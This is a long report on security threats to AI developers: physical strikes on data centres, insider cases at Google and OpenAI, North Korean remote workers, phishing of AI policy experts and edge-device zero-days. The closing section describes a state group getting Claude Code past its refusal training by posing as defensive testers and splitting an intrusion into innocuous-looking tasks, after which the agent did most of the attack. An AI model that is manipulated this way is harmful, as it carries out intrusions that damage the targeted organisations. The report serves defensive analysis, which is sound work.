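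Spreading the chips over ten sites would limit what one successful strike could destroy, but defenders would have to protect all ten, and training one model across them would require very fast connections. Even if air defences stopped nine out of ten drones, an attacker that sent twenty at a site would have about an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, told CNN that there isn't much anyone can do to harden these buildings against bombs and drones.

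Some think Iran's strategy failed. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that the strikes were meant to create hesitation about Gulf AI projects but left the reasons for building there unchanged. Cheap energy and state money are still available, and none of the reported changes to the UAE's plans is a cancellation. Iran does seem to have made the projects more expensive, which may be the most it could hope for.

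The United States has the largest concentration of AI computing. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* reports that the International Energy Agency expects the country to hold about half of the global data centre market by 2030. Drones launched from Iran can't reach American sites, so an attacker would more likely turn to sabotage or hacking. The Gulf strikes are weak evidence of how well those sites would withstand either.

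### What a military supplier holds

Iran justified the July strike by saying that Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But Iran is highly unlikely to have known whether the sites it hit in March were running any American or Israeli military work, according to the RUSI commentary. A publicly known contract may therefore be enough to make a company's buildings a target, even if they run no military work.

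International law allows attacks on sites that serve both civilian and military purposes only under certain conditions, including that the military benefit must outweigh the civilian harm. RUSI doubts that the March strikes would have met that test even if the data centres had hosted military work, given how many people depended on them. *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, argues that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims loses the immunity of a civilian facility, but it leaves out the need to weigh civilian harm.

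Military suppliers are also attractive to spies. If a company's software runs inside a military network, spies might be able to enter the network through its updates. Usage records could be revealing even without the text of requests, since a sudden rise in activity at one command might mean an operation is close. Engineers who help officers use the software learn what it is used for and where it goes wrong. If the software relies on an AI model, an enemy with a copy of that model could practise misleading it.

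The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps the armed forces select targets. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. RUSI says AWS hosts Maven, and press reports say Maven ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude and did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. There is no public evidence that the strikes interrupted Maven.

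Claude's role in particular attacks is unknown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

If Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know how the military used Claude in a given operation, a spy inside Anthropic might not be able to find out either. The detailed records may be in the military's own systems or at Palantir. But a foreign intelligence service can't be sure of this in advance, so it would still have reason to target Anthropic.

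### How rival governments describe AI companies

Iranian statements treat technology companies as participants in the war. In spring 2026, channels linked to the IRGC named 18 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and G42, as "legitimate targets". The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the channels accused the companies of using information and AI technology to enable American and Israeli "terror operations".

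China's language is more restrained. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Martin reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of software flaws quickly, link them into attack paths, and threaten China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

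Chen listed six AI risks, including cyberattacks, and put threats to China's political system first. He also complained about espionage, American technology controls and closed models, but did not discuss China's own hacking. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a similar warning about AI and hacking in June, saying that leading models could change cyber operations within months. Martin notes that reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but cyberattacks have not risen in proportion.

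Chen's article shows that a senior intelligence official regards two named American products as a security problem, though it isn't evidence that his ministry plans to steal either model. Any intelligence service that believed this would want to know what the models can do, if only to find and fix the flaws in its own country's systems first. A service that wanted to attack would have much the same reason to want a copy.

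### How much of this is commercial theft

Most known cases, such as Linwei Ding's and the extortion of the healthcare organisation, still look like attempts to obtain technology, secrets or money. No state is publicly known to have broken into a leading AI developer to shut it down or learn about its military work. UNC6508 searched for both AI and military topics, but in the mailboxes of medical institutions.

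The pattern probably reflects a real difference in how often theft and destruction occur. Theft can go unnoticed, but a burning data centre or a long outage is hard to hide, so the public record should, if anything, overstate how common destruction is compared with theft. The physical attacks also all happened during one war, between states that were already bombing each other. A developer whose sites are all in Europe or North America has good reason to spend more on preventing theft than on air defence.

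Mapping targets and preparing access for later use are as easy to hide as theft, and may begin with the same break-in. Someone who gets into a developer's network to copy training methods may also find floor plans, power contracts and lists of government customers. The victim can sometimes tell which files the intruder opened, but not what a government will do with them in a later crisis.

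## Insiders, recruiters and planted staff

Much of what an AI developer spends on keeping hackers out does nothing to stop an employee who can already open its files. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about algorithmic insights consistently ranked human intelligence, such as bribery and blackmail, as the top threat. They thought even the least capable attackers could exploit some of these weaknesses, including what former employees know.

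Nobody has counted how AI developers lose their secrets, so the ranking is an informed guess. Much of the experts' worry was also about people who aren't spies but give something away in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

A short conversation can be enough to pass on an insight, because many insights are small. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 900 characters. Reading a two-terabyte file of weights aloud at that speed would take more than 4,000 years, but a researcher could explain many training tricks in five minutes. Today's language models are built on the attention mechanism, which lets a model work out which other words matter most to the one it is processing. Workshop participants thought an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights, such as a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of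 code, are too big to pass on by talking, so a thief has to copy files.

### From first contact to departure

A recruiter starts by identifying people with access to something useful. This is fairly easy in AI, since research papers usually name their authors and employers. RAND also points out that leading researchers form a small community whose members meet at the same conferences. The approach that follows may be an invitation to give a talk, paid consulting or a job offer, and it seldom looks like espionage. The recruiter may spend months getting to know the person before asking for anything improper.

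The recruiter then gives the target a reason to cooperate. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for money, and Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited through her political views. Others act out of resentment towards an employer or as a favour to a friend. Some recruiters persuade someone to break a minor rule, then say it was a serious offence and threaten to report it unless the person keeps helping. In extreme cases they threaten the person's family.

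Once a recruit has agreed to help, collection can look like ordinary work because they mostly open files their job allows them to open. Handlers often want a good source to stay for years. Other sources leave, taking documents or what they remember.

The employer sees almost nothing of the early stages of recruitment, which take place at conferences, in restaurants and on private phones. It is most likely to learn of them when a staff member reports an odd approach. Copying files leaves records on the company's systems, but someone has to check them, and an employee who only passes on information from memory leaves no such records.

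This sequence fits the employee whom someone else recruits. Other human sources skip parts of it.

| Source | How it starts | What the employer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited employee | An outsider approaches someone who already works there | Unexplained money, new contacts, requests for access the job doesn't need |
| Volunteer | The employee offers secrets or skills to a foreign state or company | Undeclared outside work, unusual copying |
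| Planted candidate | A state trains or supplies someone who then applies for a job | Gaps or contradictions in the person's identity and work history |
| Leaver | Someone takes files or knowledge to a new job | Copying shortly before resignation; nothing if it is all in memory |
| Careless talker | Someone answers questions without realising why the other person is asking | Very little, unless a colleague overhears |

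Insiders may volunteer without being recruited if a government advertises a reward. China's talent programmes offer funding and other support to skilled people who bring their work to China. According to the US Justice Department, an engineer surnamed Gong at an American defence company travelled to China to apply for this funding and stressed that the chips he proposed to develop there had military uses. He later wrote that he "took a risk" by going. A court sentenced him to nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets.

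Planting a candidate is expensive because the state has to find a suitable person and train them into a strong applicant, perhaps years before it knows which company it wants to reach. Once hired, though, that person has the same access as any colleague.

Departing employees are the hardest to judge fairly. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can lawfully leave one developer and join another straight away. They may use their general skills there but not their old employer's secrets. RAND notes that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret.

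People who talk carelessly are vulnerable to *elicitation*, in which a collector steers an apparently innocent conversation towards the information they want. AI researchers are used to explaining their work to strangers, for example at conference poster sessions. A collector could also ask several people for one detail each, so that nobody feels they have revealed much.

### Linwei Ding and Google

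Ding moved from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he developed software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began looking for jobs in China and copying Google's files. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), prosecutors said he copied documents into Apple's notes app and uploaded them as PDFs. The uploads to his personal cloud account continued for almost a year.

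Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets. They covered the chips Google designs for AI, its systems built on graphics processors, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a network card that speeds up communication between the chips. These are technologies for training models, not the weights of any model. Ding would have needed a great deal of money and hardware to use them, which may be why he spent so much time with investors.

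Ding was soon in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company that offered him $14,800 a month, a bonus and shares. He spent October 2022 to March 2023 in China, partly raising money for Rongshu. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology. He hadn't told Google about either company. A Zhisuan document from November 2023 referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it," according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

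In December 2023 Google detected a new upload, but Ding persuaded the company's investigator that it was harmless. Less than two weeks before resigning on 26 December, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google learned only afterwards that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It locked him out of its network and checked its camera recordings, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while Ding was in China, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). The colleague said that Ding had asked for this. Google then found the earlier uploads in its records, about 19 months after the first one.

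Google found out largely because Ding advertised. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behaviour, but "not quite as blatantly." A thief who resigned and kept quiet might have got away with it, since Google had already accepted one innocent explanation.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets because Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect them. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted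 him on all 14 counts.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of all seven espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The dispute was mostly about timing. Prosecutors had to show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit when he took the files, between May 2022 and April 2023. Their best evidence came from later in 2023, when he applied to a Shanghai talent programme and wrote that he wanted to help China's computing infrastructure reach the international level. They also pointed to his plans to work with two state-controlled bodies. Chhabria wrote that this only suggested Ding had by then "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government," according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US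 judge* (2026). He saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

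On 19 October, without waiting for the appeals, the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had hosted the Beijing conference, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department says that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

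A court found that Ding stole Google's secrets while building a competing business, but a judge found too little evidence that he did it for the Chinese state. He resembles a volunteer and a departing employee more than a recruited spy. The risk to Google would have been the same if he had been recruited, because he could have opened the same files.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

Alfozan's case is at a much earlier stage, and almost everything known about it comes from prosecutors. He joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its recordings were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested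 for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI concluded the device had been there since about 28 September. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there.

OpenAI's security staff later found a second recorder in a bag belonging to Alfozan. Investigators also found that someone had asked a chatbot how to build, hide and remotely access recording devices. The questions came from an account linked to his wife, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA, arrestohet një shtetas saudit nën dyshimin se vendosi pajisje regjistrimi*. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. The company said it had no indication of unauthorised access to weights, source code or customer data.

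In November prosecutors told the court that Alfozan's personal laptop held more than 160 hours of audio. They said he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, including at least one between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. He had used AI to make transcripts, sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*. His phone held photographs of a confidential partnership document.

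A recorder that was in the room for two days can't have captured 160 hours of audio. If the prosecutors' figures are right, most of the audio must have come from an earlier placement or another device, which OpenAI failed to notice for weeks. It is less clear how much of the audio is of OpenAI meetings. A prosecutor later counted 540 recordings on one device, dozens of which captured such meetings.

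If this is a case of espionage, its new element is the alleged use of OpenAI's own tools. Prosecutors say that Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's AI agent for coding and other work, about the company's meetings with Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. He wanted the "internal context" of a visit by ministry officials on 9 September, such as messages on the company's chat system, according to a *Financial Times* account relayed in Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*. The Indian Express reports that he also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

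An AI assistant that can search a company's documents and messages can help an insider find information without having to know where to look or risk suspicion by asking too many colleagues. RAND warns that such tools may show staff information they have no direct permission to see. But the tools also keep a record of users' questions, which a conversation with a colleague probably would not. The questions to Codex are now part of the case against Alfozan.

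Prosecutors say he communicated in August and September with people at the ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha, who attended a round table that Alfozan hosted in San Francisco. They also say a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. They allege that his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

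Alfozan's lawyers say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that prosecutors have produced no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer. Some of the contacts have an innocent explanation. He was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and a familiar figure in circles where Silicon Valley and the kingdom meet, so he would be expected to know Saudi officials. That wouldn't explain recording and cataloguing meetings he had no right to attend. If he did so, he might have wanted the recordings for his own career, for the new venture or to help people negotiating with OpenAI, but the evidence made public so far doesn't show which.

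When the arrest became public, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to winning a global race for superintelligence, but the indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with interception, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say his computer held trade-secret material, though they know of no evidence of espionage. A judge first refused bail, then ordered his release in late November on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Alfozan denies the charge, and his lawyers plan to ask for a later trial date.

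### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea plants staff cheaply by having thousands of IT workers apply for remote jobs around the world under false identities, rather than training one candidate for a particular company. Most seem to be after the salary, which helps fund the state, but those hired as programmers also get access to their employer's code.

The worker usually applies with a stolen or borrowed identity and may use AI to alter a photograph or help with interviews. A paid helper in the United States receives the company's laptop, plugs it in at home and lets the worker control it from abroad, so the employer sees an American internet connection. Christina Chapman kept dozens of these laptops in her house in Arizona. Her scheme placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July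 2025.

Companies with AI work have hired some of them. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check. He turned out to be North Korean. KnowBe4 noticed when the laptop it had sent him began loading malware almost immediately, and it said he got no access to its data. In a more serious case, the Justice Department alleged in June 2025 that someone working with the scheme had got into the files of a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. The files, accessed in early 2024, included technical data under American export controls. Prosecutors have given a detailed account, but it remains an accusation.

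The evidence is thinner for companies that train leading general-purpose models. Google said in 2025 that suspected North Koreans had applied for jobs there. Amazon, which trains its own models and rents out computing power, said it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. Up to the end of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly reported hiring such an applicant. A company may not know that it has done so, and one that does know has little reason to announce it.

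Developers that want staff in the office most of the week are harder to infiltrate this way, because the worker can't come in. Their contractors and software suppliers may be easier. The group's large share of the intrusions CrowdStrike counted suggests the method often works. But a worker who mainly wants to keep a salary has a reason to avoid conspicuous theft, at least until the employer dismisses them. After being dismissed, some have threatened to publish company data unless they are paid.

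### Suspicion by nationality

Companies might conclude from the cases of Ding and Alfozan, both foreign engineers, that foreign staff are the problem. Alfozan's lawyer argued from the start that where a person was born is not evidence of anything (Combs 2026, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*). In April 2025, Ding's judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). He still let the charges go to trial, and the court later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

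Past prosecutions support this objection. Under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began during Donald Trump's first term, prosecutors charged a series of American academics of Chinese origin, and most of those cases failed. The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022. Prosecutors accused one defendant, the scientist Anming Hu, of defrauding NASA, but the judge who acquitted him found no evidence that he had intended to deceive the agency, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*.

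American AI developers depend heavily on researchers born abroad, many of them in China. If those researchers expect colleagues to treat them as suspects, some will leave or never apply, and a few may join the competitors their employers are worried about. Staff who fear being blamed are also less likely to report contact from a foreign official, so employers lose one of their few early warnings.

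Nationality is a poor filter for insiders, even when one group really is riskier. Montes and Hanssen were both American citizens. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 500 of them from a country it worries about, and that one in 250 of those 500 would pass on secrets, compared with one in 1,500 of everyone else. The first group is six times as risky, but the company would have two insiders among the 500 and three among the other 4,500. Investigating everyone from that country would put 498 innocent people under suspicion and miss three of the five insiders.

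People on the security side can reasonably reply that foreign governments don't treat all employees alike. A state can more easily put pressure on someone whose parents live within reach of its police, or appeal to their patriotism, or offer them money to come home. Ignoring this leaves the people most exposed to pressure without help. Their exposure is a reason to offer them advice and a safe way to report threats, but it is weak evidence that any one of them is disloyal.

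In both cases, conduct gave investigators far more evidence than nationality did. Ding copied files, hid a second job and had someone scan his badge. In Alfozan's case, the evidence included a hidden recorder and camera footage. Rules about copying, outside work and access to meetings can apply to everybody, and RAND makes *compartmentalisation* its main defence for insights. Each employee sees only what their own work requires, wherever they were born, so a company would need to trust each person with less.

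That also has drawbacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract good people, and researchers who can't see what their colleagues are doing may duplicate work or miss ideas. At RAND's top two levels, the measures include government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Even if these formally applied to everyone, they would most affect people with family abroad.

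## Phishing, network break-ins and attacks run by AI agents

An outsider who steals an employee's login can open whatever that employee can, so dividing up access among staff limits what both hackers and disloyal employees can reach. Stealing a login is usually easier than recruiting someone. Hackers can try hundreds of people remotely, and they risk little if an attempt fails because their own government is unlikely to extradite them.

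### From research to collection

Hackers usually begin by researching the target's employees. Research papers, conference programmes, public code and professional networking sites show who works on what, who knows whom and which software the company uses. The target sees almost none of this activity because it happens on other organisations' websites, but it can watch for new web addresses that closely resemble its own, which hackers often register before an attack.

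Hackers can then get in by phishing, which means sending a false message that persuades someone to type a password into a fake page or open a harmful file. They can also exploit a flaw in a machine that faces the internet, such as a firewall, which does not require an employee to make a mistake. A company's mail filter examines attachments, links and senders, and staff can report odd messages, but some phishing emails still get through. If each of 200 employees has a 2 per cent chance of falling for one, the chance that at least one of them does is about 98 per cent. Ten carefully researched messages that each have a one-in-five chance of working give the hackers about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, and they attract far less attention than 200 messages.

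When hackers use a stolen password, the service records the time, device and internet address of the login. A login from an unfamiliar country may set off an alarm, but careful hackers avoid this by connecting through a machine near the victim. A login by an employee on a business trip can also look the same as a hacker's.

The first account hackers break into seldom holds what they want, so they look for passwords saved in files and messages, servers the account can reach, and an administrator's account to take over. This is probably the defender's best chance to catch them, because they don't know the network and have to explore it. A sales account that suddenly tries to connect to fifty servers stands out, but a hacked researcher's account at an AI developer may be harder to notice, because researchers routinely move very large files and start jobs on thousands of machines.

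Collecting information can be the hardest stage of an attack to detect. UNC6508, the group that broke into medical institutions, needed only an email rule to keep receiving the messages it wanted. When hackers read a document through a stolen account, the log may look much the same as if the employee had read it.

Different groups may handle different stages of an attack. *Tall Tales* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, describes hackers it calls GLITTER CARP, who targeted Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad and the journalists who cover them. The researchers think this group probably only gets into accounts. If so, someone else uses the access later, and a defender who finds a stolen login but no data theft can't conclude that the hackers lost interest.

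### False invitations to AI policy experts

In July 2026 a few American experts on AI policy received emails impersonating Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the emails to a hacking group that Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls TA419 and describes as China-aligned. In February the same group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank under the subject line "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude".

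The first emails contained no links or attachments for a mail filter to examine. They invited the recipient to join an AI policy committee that didn't exist, or to contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls and supply chains. The hackers sent a link only to people who replied, and by then they had more or less accepted that the sender was real.

In the phishing campaign described in Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026), the link led first to a page that checked whether the visitor was human, which probably also kept out security companies' automated scanners. The next page looked like a shared OneDrive folder. Clicking a document opened a fake sign-in window, drawn inside the page to look like part of the Chrome browser. Whatever the victim typed went to the hackers' server, which passed it straight on to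 Microsoft.

Security specialists call this *adversary-in-the-middle* phishing. It defeats the one-time codes that many services require in addition to a password. The victim types a genuine code into the fake window, and the hackers' server submits it before it expires. Microsoft then issues a session cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the browser as already signed in. The hackers receive the cookie and can use the account without the password or another code until the session ends. Their software also accepted the "Keep me signed in" option to make the session last longer.

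To Microsoft, this looks like a successful login with the right password and code. A passkey would probably have stopped the attack. It is a secret key that stays on the user's device, and the browser will use it only at the web address where the user created it, so it won't work on a fake page, however convincing. The protection fails if the account also accepts a weaker login method, because the hackers can ask for that instead.

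The technique is weak evidence of who is using it, since criminals can buy ready-made kits. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign that stole login tokens by a similar route, starting with false notices about staff disciplinary cases. Proofpoint attributed the group to China because of its malware, its servers and its targets, which match the interests of Chinese intelligence, according to KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*. Proofpoint has seen the same group target American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least 2025. This is reasonable evidence that the hackers serve China, but it doesn't show which agency, if any, directs them. The Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and Beijing has long denied cyberespionage.

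Fewer than ten people received the emails. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He thought the message "felt slightly, nebulously off", asked others in the field and, before there was any fake page to detect, realised that the sender was an impostor. Proofpoint named no AI developer among the targets, and Anthropic was involved only because the hackers used an employee's name.

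### Why policy experts are worth the trouble

The people who received the emails worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, and policy experts don't have model weights or training methods. Proofpoint said the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone". Export controls determine which chips Chinese developers can legally buy, and chips are the larger part of the leading developers' advantage. A government that learns of a new restriction a few months early can tell its companies to buy chips before it takes effect. Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled Samsung's fast memory chips in 2024 because they expected American restrictions, even though they had only public signs to go on.

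The hackers can also use a policy expert's account to reach the officials, congressional staff and AI company policy teams the expert writes to. A message from the expert's real account passes every check on the sender, and it can continue a conversation that the recipient remembers. The hackers can get information even without a password. An analyst who answered the request for feedback on Claude's military use might have told them quite a lot through this kind of elicitation by email.

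Think tanks and university departments are usually easier to attack than the large technology companies their staff correspond with, because they seldom have comparable security teams. Outside advisers often use personal accounts that no organisation monitors.

This material may be less valuable than it seems, because think tanks publish most of what they write and officials may ignore an expert's draft advice. An inbox is much more valuable if it contains officials' replies, which may be why the hackers chose people like Engler. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reported a recent precedent, in which suspected Chinese hackers posed as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, during trade negotiations between the United States and China. They emailed government agencies, business groups, law firms, think tanks and at least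 one foreign government.

### Phishing and a break-in at OpenAI

Hackers have also tried phishing on AI developers' own staff. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that in May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent AI-themed emails to fewer than ten people connected to one leading American AI organisation. The group wanted to install a trojan, a harmful program disguised as something else, on their devices. Proofpoint, which found the emails, didn't name the organisation.

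In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had sent phishing emails to its employees at both work and personal addresses. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with errors and attached a file that supposedly listed them. Opening it would have installed malware that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI said its filters had kept the emails out of employees' work inboxes. Proofpoint had used almost the same name for the group it reported in May, so the unnamed organisation in that report may well have been OpenAI.

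SweetSpecter also used ChatGPT to research software flaws and fix its scripts. OpenAI found the group's accounts and closed them. The accounts gave OpenAI a record of its attackers' work, which few other targets get.

In an earlier intrusion that went further, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details from a forum where employees discussed new technology, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but didn't make the breach public, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they didn't inform the FBI.

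No public evidence has tied this breach to a state, but the judgement that the hacker was a private individual came from OpenAI's executives, who had an interest in a reassuring answer. The hacker's identity matters less for judging how exposed the company was, because an internal discussion forum is where researchers would write down their shorter algorithmic insights.

### Zero-days at the edge of the network

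Some hackers break in by exploiting software flaws instead of deceiving employees. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has issued a fix, so even a company that installs every update promptly is vulnerable. Groups linked to China have repeatedly used zero-days in firewalls, the gateways staff use to connect from home, and similar equipment at the edge of a company's network.

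These devices make good targets because they must be reachable from the internet, and incoming passwords and traffic pass through them. Owners usually can't install their own monitoring software on them, so an intruder who stays on the device can avoid the tools that would detect them on a laptop. Attackers may also be able to use one flaw against thousands of organisations that bought the same product. Google counted 75 zero-days that attackers used in 2024, 20 of them in security and networking products.

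Chinese law may help the country's hackers. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 Atlantic Council report that the ministry's system shares these reports with bodies that work with the Ministry of State Security. The intelligence service could therefore learn of flaws early, but this finding does not show how often it has used them.

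The best-documented recent campaign against technology firms used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders get back into a system. Google reported in September 2025 that UNC5221, a group it links to China, and related hackers had installed it on network equipment and on servers that manage other computers. The victims were law firms, outsourcing companies, online software providers and other technology companies, mostly in the United States, and Google did not name any AI developers among them.

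The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. In at least one case they got in through a zero-day. In many others Google couldn't tell how they got in, because the victim had kept its logs for less time than the intruders had been inside. The hackers often read the email of developers, system administrators and people whose work touched on Chinese interests. Google suspected that they were also using what they stole to find new zero-days, and that break-ins at software providers gave them a path to the providers' customers.

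AI developers use the same kinds of equipment and buy online software from the same kinds of companies. They can shorten an intruder's stay by keeping logs longer and storing them away from the device, but neither measure prevents the break-in.

### Claude Code and about thirty targets

Much of the work in an intrusion is tedious, such as listing machines, trying passwords, reading files and recording the findings. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can do a large part of this work.

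In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) concludes that a Chinese state-sponsored group used the agent against roughly thirty organisations: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It did not name the victims or say that any AI developer was among them.

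Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The hackers got round the training by claiming to work for genuine security firms and to be running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate alone, and gave these to separate copies of the model. Anthropic divides the operation into six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
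|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and persuaded Claude to help |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding a way in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an attack, in 1 to 4 hours | Reviewed the plan and approved it, in 2 to 10 minutes |
| Spreading | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen logins and access to the most sensitive systems |
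| Collecting data | Copied a database and sorted it by value to an intelligence service, in 2 to 6 hours | Decided what to take, in 5 to 20 minutes |
| Keeping records | Wrote notes so that the work could resume after a break | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

The times come from two examples in Anthropic's account. At those rates, one person could supervise around twenty jobs at once, if the jobs didn't all need attention at the same moment. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. If people did the rest, each of them got through five to ten times as much as they would have alone, so ten hackers could do the work of 50 to 100. A group at RAND's OC3 could then do nearly as much work as a group with the headcount of OC4. It would still lack the other things a state brings to an OC4 operation, such as a stock of zero-days or agents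 who can bribe an employee.

The percentages are less precise than they seem, because the model's share of the work depends on how one counts actions. If every action counts equally, testing a thousand passwords counts a thousand times as much as choosing a target.

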